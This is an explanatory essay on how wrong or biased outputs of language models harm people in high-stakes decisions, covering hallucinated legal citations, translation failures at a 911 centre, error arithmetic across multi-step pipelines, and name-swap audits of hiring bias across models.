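# Harms from wrong or biased outputs of language systems used in decisions, and the case for cautious deployment

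## Language systems in decisions, and what justifies acting on their output

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. NLP systems are programs that do things like filter spam, translate letters or answer questions. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Public bodies, hospitals and employers now use these systems in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect a person's rights, health, livelihood or safety. When the output is wrong or biased, a person can lose a job, a treatment or asylum on unsound grounds. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens and where in the process it starts, and they disagree about how much institutions should limit their use of these systems in the meantime.

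An LLM writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. The model computes how probable each possible continuation is given the text so far, and the software picks one of the probable ones, appends it and repeats. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a prompt about the first person to walk on the moon. The model produces "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often follow such a phrase in its training data. The reply is true, but it comes from a pattern in texts about the landing, not from any contact with the event. Further training and access to documents raise the share of probable replies that are also true, but they don't guarantee that any particular reply is true. An output error is a false statement, an omission or a distortion, measured against the source or the facts. A hallucination is content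 that has no basis in either.

### Four roles in a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can cover four broad functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Language systems play four roles that follow roughly the same order. In each role, the system takes in a text and produces an output, which somebody may or may not read. A decision follows that affects a person.

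| Role | Source text | Output | Reader | Decision | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file | Recorded home visit | Draft case note | Social worker, later a manager | What support a family gets | Parent and child |
| Scoring or ranking | Student's essay | Grade | Teacher or admissions office | Pass, fail or a place on a course | Student |
| Recommending | Two job applications | Advice to interview one of them | Hiring manager | Whom to invite | Both applicants |
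| Deciding alone | Prescription history and patient's answers | Renewal or escalation | Nobody, if the renewal goes straight through | The output itself | Patient |

Errors can affect a decision even when a language system only helps prepare the file. Social workers in Britain have begun to use software that transcribes their conversations. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) expects that it could give them considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Parker works, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils for its study. Many reported saving time, but according to Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, they differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight.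 The manager who reads the note was not at the visit, so if the draft leaves out a mother's explanation of a bruise, the manager cannot tell from the note that anything is missing.

A score reveals less than a summary because the reader sees only a number, not what produced it. A recommendation goes further by naming an option. A hiring manager can still reject the recommendation, but people tend to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

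The current example of a system that decides alone is in Utah. Early in 2026 the state let a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions online without a visit to the doctor. This alarmed doctors, lawyers and public health experts, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, lists doctors' review of the output for the first 250 patients among the pilot's safeguards. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the service checks that the patient is in Utah, retrieves the prescription history, lists the medicines that qualify and asks a series of structured clinical questions. After validation in each class of medicines, renewals go through without a doctor's direct involvement.

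Information the system does not receive cannot affect the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) therefore considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. Without that access, the system would miss a kidney problem that appears only in the record and that the patient does not think to mention.

### Wrong decisions and unjustified decisions

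A decision is wrong when its result does not fit the facts or the rule it applies, as when an insurer refuses an honest claim. It is unjustified when its grounds do not support it, even if the result happens to be right. Suppose a housing officer refuses an application because a machine-written summary says the applicant owns a flat, which the model hallucinated. The applicant earns more than the scheme allows, but nobody checked this, so the refusal is correct only by luck. An auditor who checked only whether results matched entitlements would count it as a success, and the same error would deny a home to the next applicant whose income was low enough to qualify. A decision can also be justified but wrong, as when a doctor relies on a sound laboratory test in one of the rare cases where it fails.

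In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the same gap in essay grading. Software trained to reproduce teachers' grades may give higher marks to sophisticated vocabulary. Good writers tend to use such vocabulary, so the marks often agree with the teachers'. But counting long words doesn't assess whether the argument holds together or the facts are correct, and a student who writes a clear, true essay in short words gets a low mark for no good reason. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a score measures what the decision is supposed to rest on.

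The same chapter borrows a distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the rule changes from case to case, or because the rule has no sensible basis. A coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is arbitrary in the second way, even if the rule is the same for every runner. Conventional software removes the first kind of arbitrariness but not the second. An LLM may not remove even the first, because its output can change from one run to the next.

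### Epistemic and moral justification

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two kinds of justification an institution needs before it uses a model on people. Epistemic justification requires that the output be reliable enough, and moral justification requires that the use be fair and legitimate and respect the well-being of those it affects. They treat the first as something like a precondition of the second, because an institution that uses an unreliable model will almost inevitably treat people unfairly.

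Developers test a model's reliability by running it on data they held back and counting the errors. The count is a good estimate of later performance if the test set is large enough and later cases resemble the test cases, but the second condition often fails in practice. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate this with a variation on the sneaker example, in which the only shop in town sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Sneaker colour then predicts speed well on any test set drawn from that town until a second shop opens, and a tester who sees only the success rate can't tell that the prediction depends on there being one shop.

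No general figure defines how reliable a system must be to justify acting on its output. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that deployed prediction models typically score between 0.7 and 0.8 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. One of their examples is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. An agency using a tool with a score in that range may well do better than it did before, but it will still investigate some families without cause and miss some children in danger.

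Morally justifying a decision based on a model's output takes more than a low error rate. A job applicant may want to know whether the employer used race or sex, whether the model works equally well for different groups, and how much the score counted. A citizen facing a public authority can demand reasons that rest on shared principles. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration in both how they form beliefs and how they act on them, and that opaque systems sometimes lead them to breach those duties. If so, a decision-maker can wrong someone even when the model is accurate.

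### Why 90 per cent is not 90 per cent

The gap between a good track record and a justified decision is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take an insurer whose text classifier reads claim letters and flags those that look fraudulent. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent: it flags 90 of every 100 fraudulent claims. Its specificity is also 90 per cent: it leaves alone 90 of every 100 honest ones. Two per cent of claims are fraudulent. For 10,000 claims the counts are these:

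| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 people with a flag, 180 have committed fraud, which is about 15.5 per cent. The other 980 are honest. Written as a formula, with *F* for fraud:

P(F | flag) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.155

Sensitivity is the probability of a flag given fraud, but the insurer needs the probability of fraud given a flag. The two differ because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among honest claimants produces many false flags. Overall accuracy does not help either, because a program that never flagged anyone would catch no fraud but still classify 98 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 90 per cent (9,000 of 10,000) for the classifier.

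The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fraud is in the vendor's test set. If half the claims in the test set were fraudulent, 90 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. If 20 per cent were fraudulent, the share would be 69 per cent. For 90 per cent of flags to be correct at the real fraud rate of 2 per cent, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise to about 99.8 per cent.

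The flag is still useful. It raises the probability of fraud almost eightfold, from 2 to 15.5 per cent, which may well justify asking for a receipt. It does not justify refusing to pay, because the insurer would turn away more than five honest people for every fraudster it stopped. A second check with the same error rates would leave 162 fraudulent and 98 honest claims, so 62 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct, but only if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. Many institutions depend on a human in the loop, a person who reviews or makes each decision with the system's output in view. A reviewer who starts from the flag and relies on it is not an independent check.

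### From the track record to the person

Even a much better track record would not show whether a model is right in the case being decided, because it describes the model's performance over many cases. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue and is right 95 per cent of the time. It puts Yaojun at high risk because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the reasoning that works for most vegans fails for him. He can accept the 95 per cent figure and still have grounds for thinking that the model is wrong about him. In another of their cases, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because of her ratio of debt to income, but that figure may be out of date or mistyped, which no test of the model would uncover.

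Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion, that statistics alone can never justify a decision against an individual. In their best-known case, which Chiao presents, ninety-nine of a hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, one refrains, and no evidence identifies him. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict on that basis. They feel that a fact about many people just like you is different from a fact about you. If they are right, a more accurate classifier would not help, because its output would still describe people with similar data.

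Chiao rejects the general conclusion. Trusting an eyewitness also depends on a generalisation, that people usually see and remember well. A judge who refuses bail because of a defendant's demeanour, employment and drug use is generalising from personal experience that nobody has checked, whereas a risk tool has at least been tested. There is also always some reason to prefer the more accurate verdict, even where other values outweigh it. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, reach a related view on different grounds, arguing that some probabilities that software computes are more than bare statistics and can meet a court's standard of proof. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, keeps the right to be treated as an individual but reads it as a claim to a fair share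 of the law's burdens. On this reading, prediction is permissible where people can anticipate which variables count and avoid them.

Chiao's argument rules out a blanket ban on generalising, which would leave judges and doctors with nothing to base decisions on. But it does little to justify an institution that acts on a score and refuses to consider anything else. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated system that assessed ill people's need for a state-funded caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was accurate, but it made the person appear to need less care rather than more. People can often supply the missing fact with little effort, so a procedure that gives them no chance to do so is hard to defend as a way of saving effort. This is one reason for contestability, the practical ability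 of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed.

LLM advice often has no track record, because many of the questions people ask a model have no answer to look up. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, therefore tried to assess single recommendations. They gave seven models 100 everyday choices between two options. They repeated each question ten times and also reworded it without changing its meaning, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which was worse. If a model's choice flipped, they classed the recommendation as having no warrant, meaning that it had no support even in the situation the question described. That happened in 25 of the 100 cases for the best model on this measure and in 81 for the worst. They also moved the question to narrower and then wider settings to test how broadly a stable recommendation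 held.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their recommendations would stay the same. Two models reported complete confidence when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat hall or 750 in a 1,000-seat hall, yet their choices changed when the question was repeated and reworded. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model's choice may change simply because the two options are about equally good, but a manager who saw only one run would not know this. Stability doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Still, the recommendations that survived more tests tended to be ones on which people, asked independently, agreed with each other. This link was significant for six of the seven models.

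### Bias, and two kinds of harm

Bias here means a systematic difference in outputs between groups of people that the purpose of the decision does not justify. A test for court interpreters can justifiably give lower marks to people with a poor command of the language, but a score for warehouse applicants probably cannot. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that calling a system's behaviour biased means judging it harmful, and that anyone who does so should explain whom it harms, how and why. They read 146 papers on bias in NLP systems and found that many did not explain this. Researchers had used "racial bias" to describe both how texts portray people, as when word associations linked African American names with unpleasant words, and how systems treat writers, as when filters rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive.

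Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers using an earlier distinction between allocational and representational harms. Allocational harms arise when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harms arise when a system shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A ranking that moves qualified women down a shortlist causes allocational harm. A summarising system that describes upset fathers as aggressive more often when they belong to one ethnic group causes representational harm, which can lead to allocational harm when a manager later reads the file. Blodgett and colleagues consider representational harm a harm in itself, because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place.

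Thirty of the 146 papers gave harms of allocation as a motive for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. The rest mostly examined outputs without studying their effect on decisions such as résumé screening. The survey ended in May 2020, before LLMs came into wide use, but the difficulty it identified remains. Researchers can find stereotypes by reading a model's output, but to find unfair allocation they have to track how people act on that output and who gets what as a result.

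A bias of this kind can escape notice. Suppose a tenth of the insurer's claimants write in a second language, and the classifier flags 20 per cent of the honest ones among them instead of 10. The fraud rate and the classifier's sensitivity are the same as for other claimants. An honest person in this group is then twice as likely to be flagged, and only 8.4 per cent of the group's flags are correct. Yet specificity across all claimants falls from 90 to just 89 per cent, which few managers would notice.

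Equal error rates would remove that unfairness, but using the system could still be morally unjustified. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that firms can fairly easily produce parity between groups while avoiding the question of whether they should use the system at all. They discuss a healthcare algorithm, not a language system, that underestimated how much Black patients would gain from a programme of extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of treatment, and equally ill Black patients had cost less to treat. The usual explanation is that cost was a poor proxy for medical need and that a better target would fix the problem. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that the healthcare system's goal may have been to save money, in which case a more accurate model would only have served the wrong goal more effectively.

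## Errors in summaries, translations and answers

Anyone can see an output error in a single file by comparing the output with its source, whereas an auditor looking for bias has to compare the results of many people. Suppose a woman applying for a disability benefit tells an interviewer, "I can walk to the corner shop, but I have to stop twice, and the next day I can't get out of bed." Errors can enter her statement in six ways before a caseworker reads it.

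| Error | Entry in the file | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | She can walk to the corner shop. | The stops and the day in bed are missing. |
| Invention | She walks to the shop with a stick. | Nobody mentioned a stick. |
| Distortion | She is sometimes tired after walking to the shop. | A day in bed has shrunk to tiredness. |
| Mistranslation | The next day she does not want to get up. | The translation turned inability into reluctance. |
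| Mistranscription | "The next day I can get out of bed." | The software took "can't" for "can". |
| False citation | Under guidance note 14, one walk to a shop is enough to refuse. | Note 14 does not exist, or contains no such rule. |

Each entry reads like something a competent assistant might have written, and most of them would count against her.

### How a model comes to make each error

A summary of a 60-page file has to leave out nearly everything, and a model tends to keep the kind of information that summaries in its training data kept. Those summaries would usually include a diagnosis, but seldom a person's condition the day after a walk to the shop. When a file is long, some products pass only selected passages to the model, so the summary cannot include facts that appear only in the others.

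Models can also invent details that are common in similar texts. Reports on people with poor mobility often mention a stick, so a sentence about a stick is probable even if the interview never mentioned one. Training can make this worse if developers give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses then outscores one that sometimes abstains, so training on these scores favours guessing.

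Models distort text when they reword it, because they tend to replace unusual statements with more common ones and easily drop small words such as "twice" or "only". The user's instruction can also distort the result. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes a police officer who uploaded an interview transcript to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it left the offender's four-year sentence in place. A statement written to such instructions can misrepresent a witness even if every fact in it is true, because the emphasis is not the witness's own.

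Translation models learn from existing texts, which are plentiful for formal French and scarce for many other languages and dialects. When a message contains a spelling or an idiom unlike anything in the training data, the model still produces a probable English sentence. Speech recognition software similarly weighs the sound against the words that usually occur together. In a noisy room, or with an unfamiliar accent, it may choose the usual wording over what the speaker said. It could confuse "can" and "can't", for example, because they differ by one faint consonant.

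Language systems can also misread scanned documents. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the best model scored 45.3 per cent on recognising text in pictures. In an earlier round of the test, every model failed 37.2 per cent of such items. A clean typed letter is probably much easier to read than these test pictures, but public offices also receive phone photographs of crumpled letters.

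False citations are easy to produce because citations have a rigid form. A model that has processed thousands of them can fill in two names, a court, a year and a number for a case that does not exist.

Fluent wording hides all of these errors. A human note-taker who misses a sentence often leaves a gap or writes "unclear". A model's prose reads just as smoothly where its content is wrong, because the software produces probable words in either case. Readers therefore can't treat smooth writing as a sign of care, though that is a fair rule of thumb with human authors.

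### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than inventions. A caseworker who reads that the woman uses a stick can search the transcript for it or ask her. To notice that the day in bed is missing, the caseworker must either know about it already or read the whole transcript and compare. A ten-sentence summary of a 60-page file can be checked for inventions by looking up ten claims, but checking it for omissions means reading all 60 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Links from each sentence to its source speed up the search for inventions but don't reveal missing facts.

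Omissions are also harder to define. Every summary leaves things out, and whether a gap matters depends on the rule used to make the decision. If the benefit depends on whether someone can walk a distance repeatedly, the day in bed may decide the claim. A general instruction to summarise the interview does not include that rule, so nothing in it indicates that the model should keep the fact. The claimant would spot the gap at once, but she may see only the decision letter. An official who reads a machine-made summary of an asylum interview faces the same problem.

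### Translation in an emergency

Mistranslation is dangerous where the reader cannot understand the original and has little time to ask. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied such a case at a 911 emergency call centre in Ohio that serves a city of 900,000 people. The centre already accepted text messages in English and had added automatic translation, advertised as covering 55 languages.

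Court and Elsner work at Ohio State University, and Downing is a social worker who leads a team helping refugee and immigrant victims of crime. At the end of September 2025, Court and Downing visited the centre with two of Downing's colleagues, native speakers of Arabic and Nepali. They tested the system on phrases from real text messages, chosen to include typing errors, dialect, idioms and switches between languages. Staff and a representative of the software company were present.

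Both native speakers had trouble with the system. It was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages, and it struggled with dialect words and spellings. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost exclusively in Latin letters. Downing's colleague was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts also got through on only one mobile network.

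The way the tool was deployed made errors hard to catch. The dispatcher saw both the original and the translation, but usually could not read the original. The sender saw neither the translation nor which language the software had detected, and was not told that a machine was translating. Yet the sender, who often knew some English, was more likely than the dispatcher to recognise a mistake. No human translator reviewed the messages, even afterwards. The vendor had given the staff no evaluation data, and nobody was measuring whether the tool shortened response times, its stated purpose.

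Supporters of machine translation often compare it with having no language help at all. Court and colleagues object that this baseline is too low, because the law requires language access and the centre already had human interpreters for voice calls. Interpreters assisted with about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024. The centre prefers calls because a dispatcher can hear distress and background noise, and it meant the texts as an extra. But local journalists reported that people could text instead of relying on interpreters, and someone who followed that advice could get worse help than before. For a person who cannot safely speak aloud, though, a flawed translation may be better than a message nobody at the centre can read.

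Court and colleagues do not want to keep LLMs out of emergency services altogether, though they suggest that 911 may not be the best place to pilot automatic translation. They recommend that:

- vendors disclose how well the system translates each pair of languages under conditions like those of an emergency, using human judgement as well as automatic scores;
- every product come with a model card, a document that sets out its intended uses and known risks;
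- buyers analyse likely failures before they sign, and pay for human interpreters as a backup;
- operators keep testing the system on real messages and publish the scores;
- both parties see the translation, confirm the language and can switch to a human interpreter.

They accept that long notices might slow an urgent exchange, and say somebody should test this. Their evidence is thin in places. It comes from one centre and a short demonstration, so it gives no error rate, and they never established exactly which model was running. They report no injuries from mistranslation. But the problem with Nepali was clear even without an error rate, since the system could not recognise the script most local speakers use.

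### Citations to cases that do not exist

False citations are unusually well documented because judges look up the authorities cited and publish what they find. Cronkite News (2025) describes a brief by an Arizona lawyer whose client was appealing the denial of a Social Security claim. The client's claim depended on the brief, which cited 19 cases. Judge Alison Bachus found 12 of the citations fabricated, misleading or unsupported. Three of the cases did not exist, though each carried a case number and the initials of a real judge of that court. Bachus wrote that the defects were consistent with AI hallucinations and sanctioned the lawyer.

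Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell during the year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. AI use was growing at the same time. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. The fall in cases therefore probably reflects real progress, though lawyers may also have started to check more.

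The total in *AI Hallucination Cases* is a minimum. Charlotin writes in his notes to the database that it generally covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and that fake citations in general are more numerous. Calculating an error rate from the total would require knowing how many filings people drafted with AI. According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer.

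Access to real documents does not fully prevent hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Newer models may hallucinate less.

A citation can be false even when the case is real. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Charlotin also records false quotations, misdescribed cases and cases that a later court overturned. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations from real cases. After this was discovered, he deleted the quotation marks but kept his wrong description of what the courts had decided. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught the errors in either version.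 The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) wrote up the decision to continue prosecuting a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the record referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which does not exist. The prosecutor later said she had meant a different case, decided in 2009. The court did not explain how the citation arose. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer in an internet search.

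The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after the prosecutor made it. The false citation stayed in the record until the CPS disclosed it in October and the boy's lawyers looked for the case. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory, but found that none of the legal principles in the record was wrong and let the decision stand. Someone challenging a refused benefit without a lawyer would have been less likely to discover the error.

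The CPS had already admitted in July to putting hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. According to Law Gazette, the CPS's position is that AI may have been the immediate source of the error, but the operative cause was a human failure to verify the authorities. That position is fair for citations, which lawyers must verify, but harder to apply to summaries, because verifying everything in a summary means reading the whole file.

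### How often current models err

Error rates depend on the questions and on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter measure, which grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted how often a model was right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Yet with four attempts they could get at least one right answer in every family, so they had the ability but did not apply it every time.

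The single-try score is the chance that one simple answer is right. A caseworker who asks one such question about each of 50 files should expect one or two wrong answers, with no sign of which they are. The consistency score is closer to the chance that the model will handle several similar letters or forms without a mistake. At 85.8 per cent, it makes at least one mistake in about one set out of seven. A caseworker can learn little about consistency from one good answer, and two applicants with equivalent papers may get different results.

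Neither score is an error rate for casework. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so their test is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. But each question tests a single elementary skill, while summarising a long file takes many. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text, so a model's reading of a scanned form deserves more suspicion than its reading of a typed one. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so an office that buys a cheap, fast model cannot assume it will score as well as the best.

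How often a model guesses when it does not know a fact also matters. To measure this, a tester takes the questions the model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The table shows the effect of different guessing rates on four imaginary models that can each answer 70 of 100 factual questions correctly.

| Imaginary model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
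|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 18 | 12 | 20% |
| B | 40% | 12 | 18 | 15% |
| C | 20% | 6 | 24 | 8% |
| D | 10% | 3 | 27 | 4% |

A guessing rate of 60 per cent means that the model guesses on 60 per cent of the questions it cannot answer, not that 60 per cent of its answers are wrong. A caseworker who asks which form a widow needs can look it up if the answer is "I don't know", but a confident wrong answer gives no reason to look. A model that can answer fewer questions but declines more often can therefore be safer. If it could answer only 50 of the 100 questions and guessed on 10 per cent of the rest, it would give five wrong answers, against 18 for model A. Guessing rates matter most for questions that a model answers from memory, and less for summaries of a document that it has been given.

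### Five steps at 98 per cent

A case file may pass through several automated steps. Suppose software transcribes an interview, translates the transcript, summarises it, finds the relevant rule and drafts a recommendation. Each step is right in 98 per cent of cases. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The chance that a file comes through without any error is then:

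P(no error) = 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

If a file passes through five steps, each 98 per cent accurate, and errors at each step are independent, about 96 of every 1,000 files would contain at least one error. An auditor who examined any single step would find only 20. At 96 per cent accuracy per step, the whole chain would be right in about 82 per cent of cases. For the whole chain to be right in 98 per cent of cases, each step would have to be about 99.6 per cent accurate.

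Errors are not independent when the same files cause trouble at several steps, and this overlap raises the overall accuracy. If all five steps went wrong on the same 20 files, the other 980 would be clean and the chain would be right 98 per cent of the time. If no two steps went wrong on the same file, it would be right 90 per cent of the time. So 90 per cent is the worst case, provided that every step averages 98 per cent within the chain. The translator may average less than that if the vendor tested it on tidy text and the transcripts are full of half-sentences.

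As with the insurer's fraud flags, the overall figure can hide who gets the errors. Suppose one applicant in ten speaks a dialect that the software handles badly, and each step is right for only 90 per cent of these people. Each step is right about 98.9 per cent of the time for everyone else, which keeps the average at 98. If errors are independent within each group, about 91 per cent of all files have no errors. The share is about 95 per cent for the other applicants and 59 per cent (0.90⁵) for the dialect speakers.

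## Testing for bias by changing only the name

In a correspondence audit, the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually a name, and compares the results. This rules out other explanations for a gap. When an employer's software invites fewer Black applicants than white ones, the software may be biased, but the two groups may also differ in experience, schooling or the jobs they apply for. If the results for identical applications differ by more than chance would explain, the cue must be the reason.

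Economists developed the method to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the experiment's callback rate was about 6.5 per cent for distinctively Black names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for white names. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points from some 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

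An LLM is easier to audit than an employer. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so field experimenters have to vary the résumés and average over many employers. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the previous one, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names and compare the answers directly.

### The callback gap and McNemar's test

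Gao and colleagues built 24,024 such pairs for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States. Within a pair, education, work history, age and gender were the same. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The callback gap is the difference between two rates:

gap = P(yes | white name) − P(yes | Black name)

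GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both names the same answer in 22,628 pairs. Those pairs add equally to both rates and cancel out. In 953 pairs only the white name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did, so:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such an imbalance. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two names got different answers. If the model had no overall preference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 698 would fall each way. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is:

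χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so chance is extremely unlikely to explain a value of 185.6. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

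A model's answers can often differ between names even when the overall gap is small. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, gave different answers in 2,282 pairs, which is nearly one in ten and far more than GPT-3.5-turbo. Of these, 1,099 favoured the white name and 1,183 favoured the Black name, so the gap was only 0.35 points in favour of Black names and was not statistically significant. Some of the differences may be random, since a model's answer can vary even when the request stays the same.

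### A reversal between older and newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for race and 13 for gender. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model. Positive numbers in the table are gaps in favour of white or male names, and negative numbers are gaps in favour of Black or female names. "n.s." marks gaps that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
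|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 n.s. | +0.11 n.s. |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 n.s. | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 n.s. | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 n.s. | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 n.s. |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
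| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured white or male names. Every later model had either no clear racial gap or a gap in favour of Black names, and ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women. A few of the smallest gaps are weak evidence, because testing 14 models may produce a significant result by chance. The racial gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma do not pass a stricter threshold that accounts for this.

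Gao and colleagues suggest that the early model reproduced patterns in its training text, that developers' later training pushed models towards the opposite bias, and that newer methods are bringing them towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. But Gao and colleagues did not test the effect of training, and one model is weak evidence about a whole generation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Overall, those models were already about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé.

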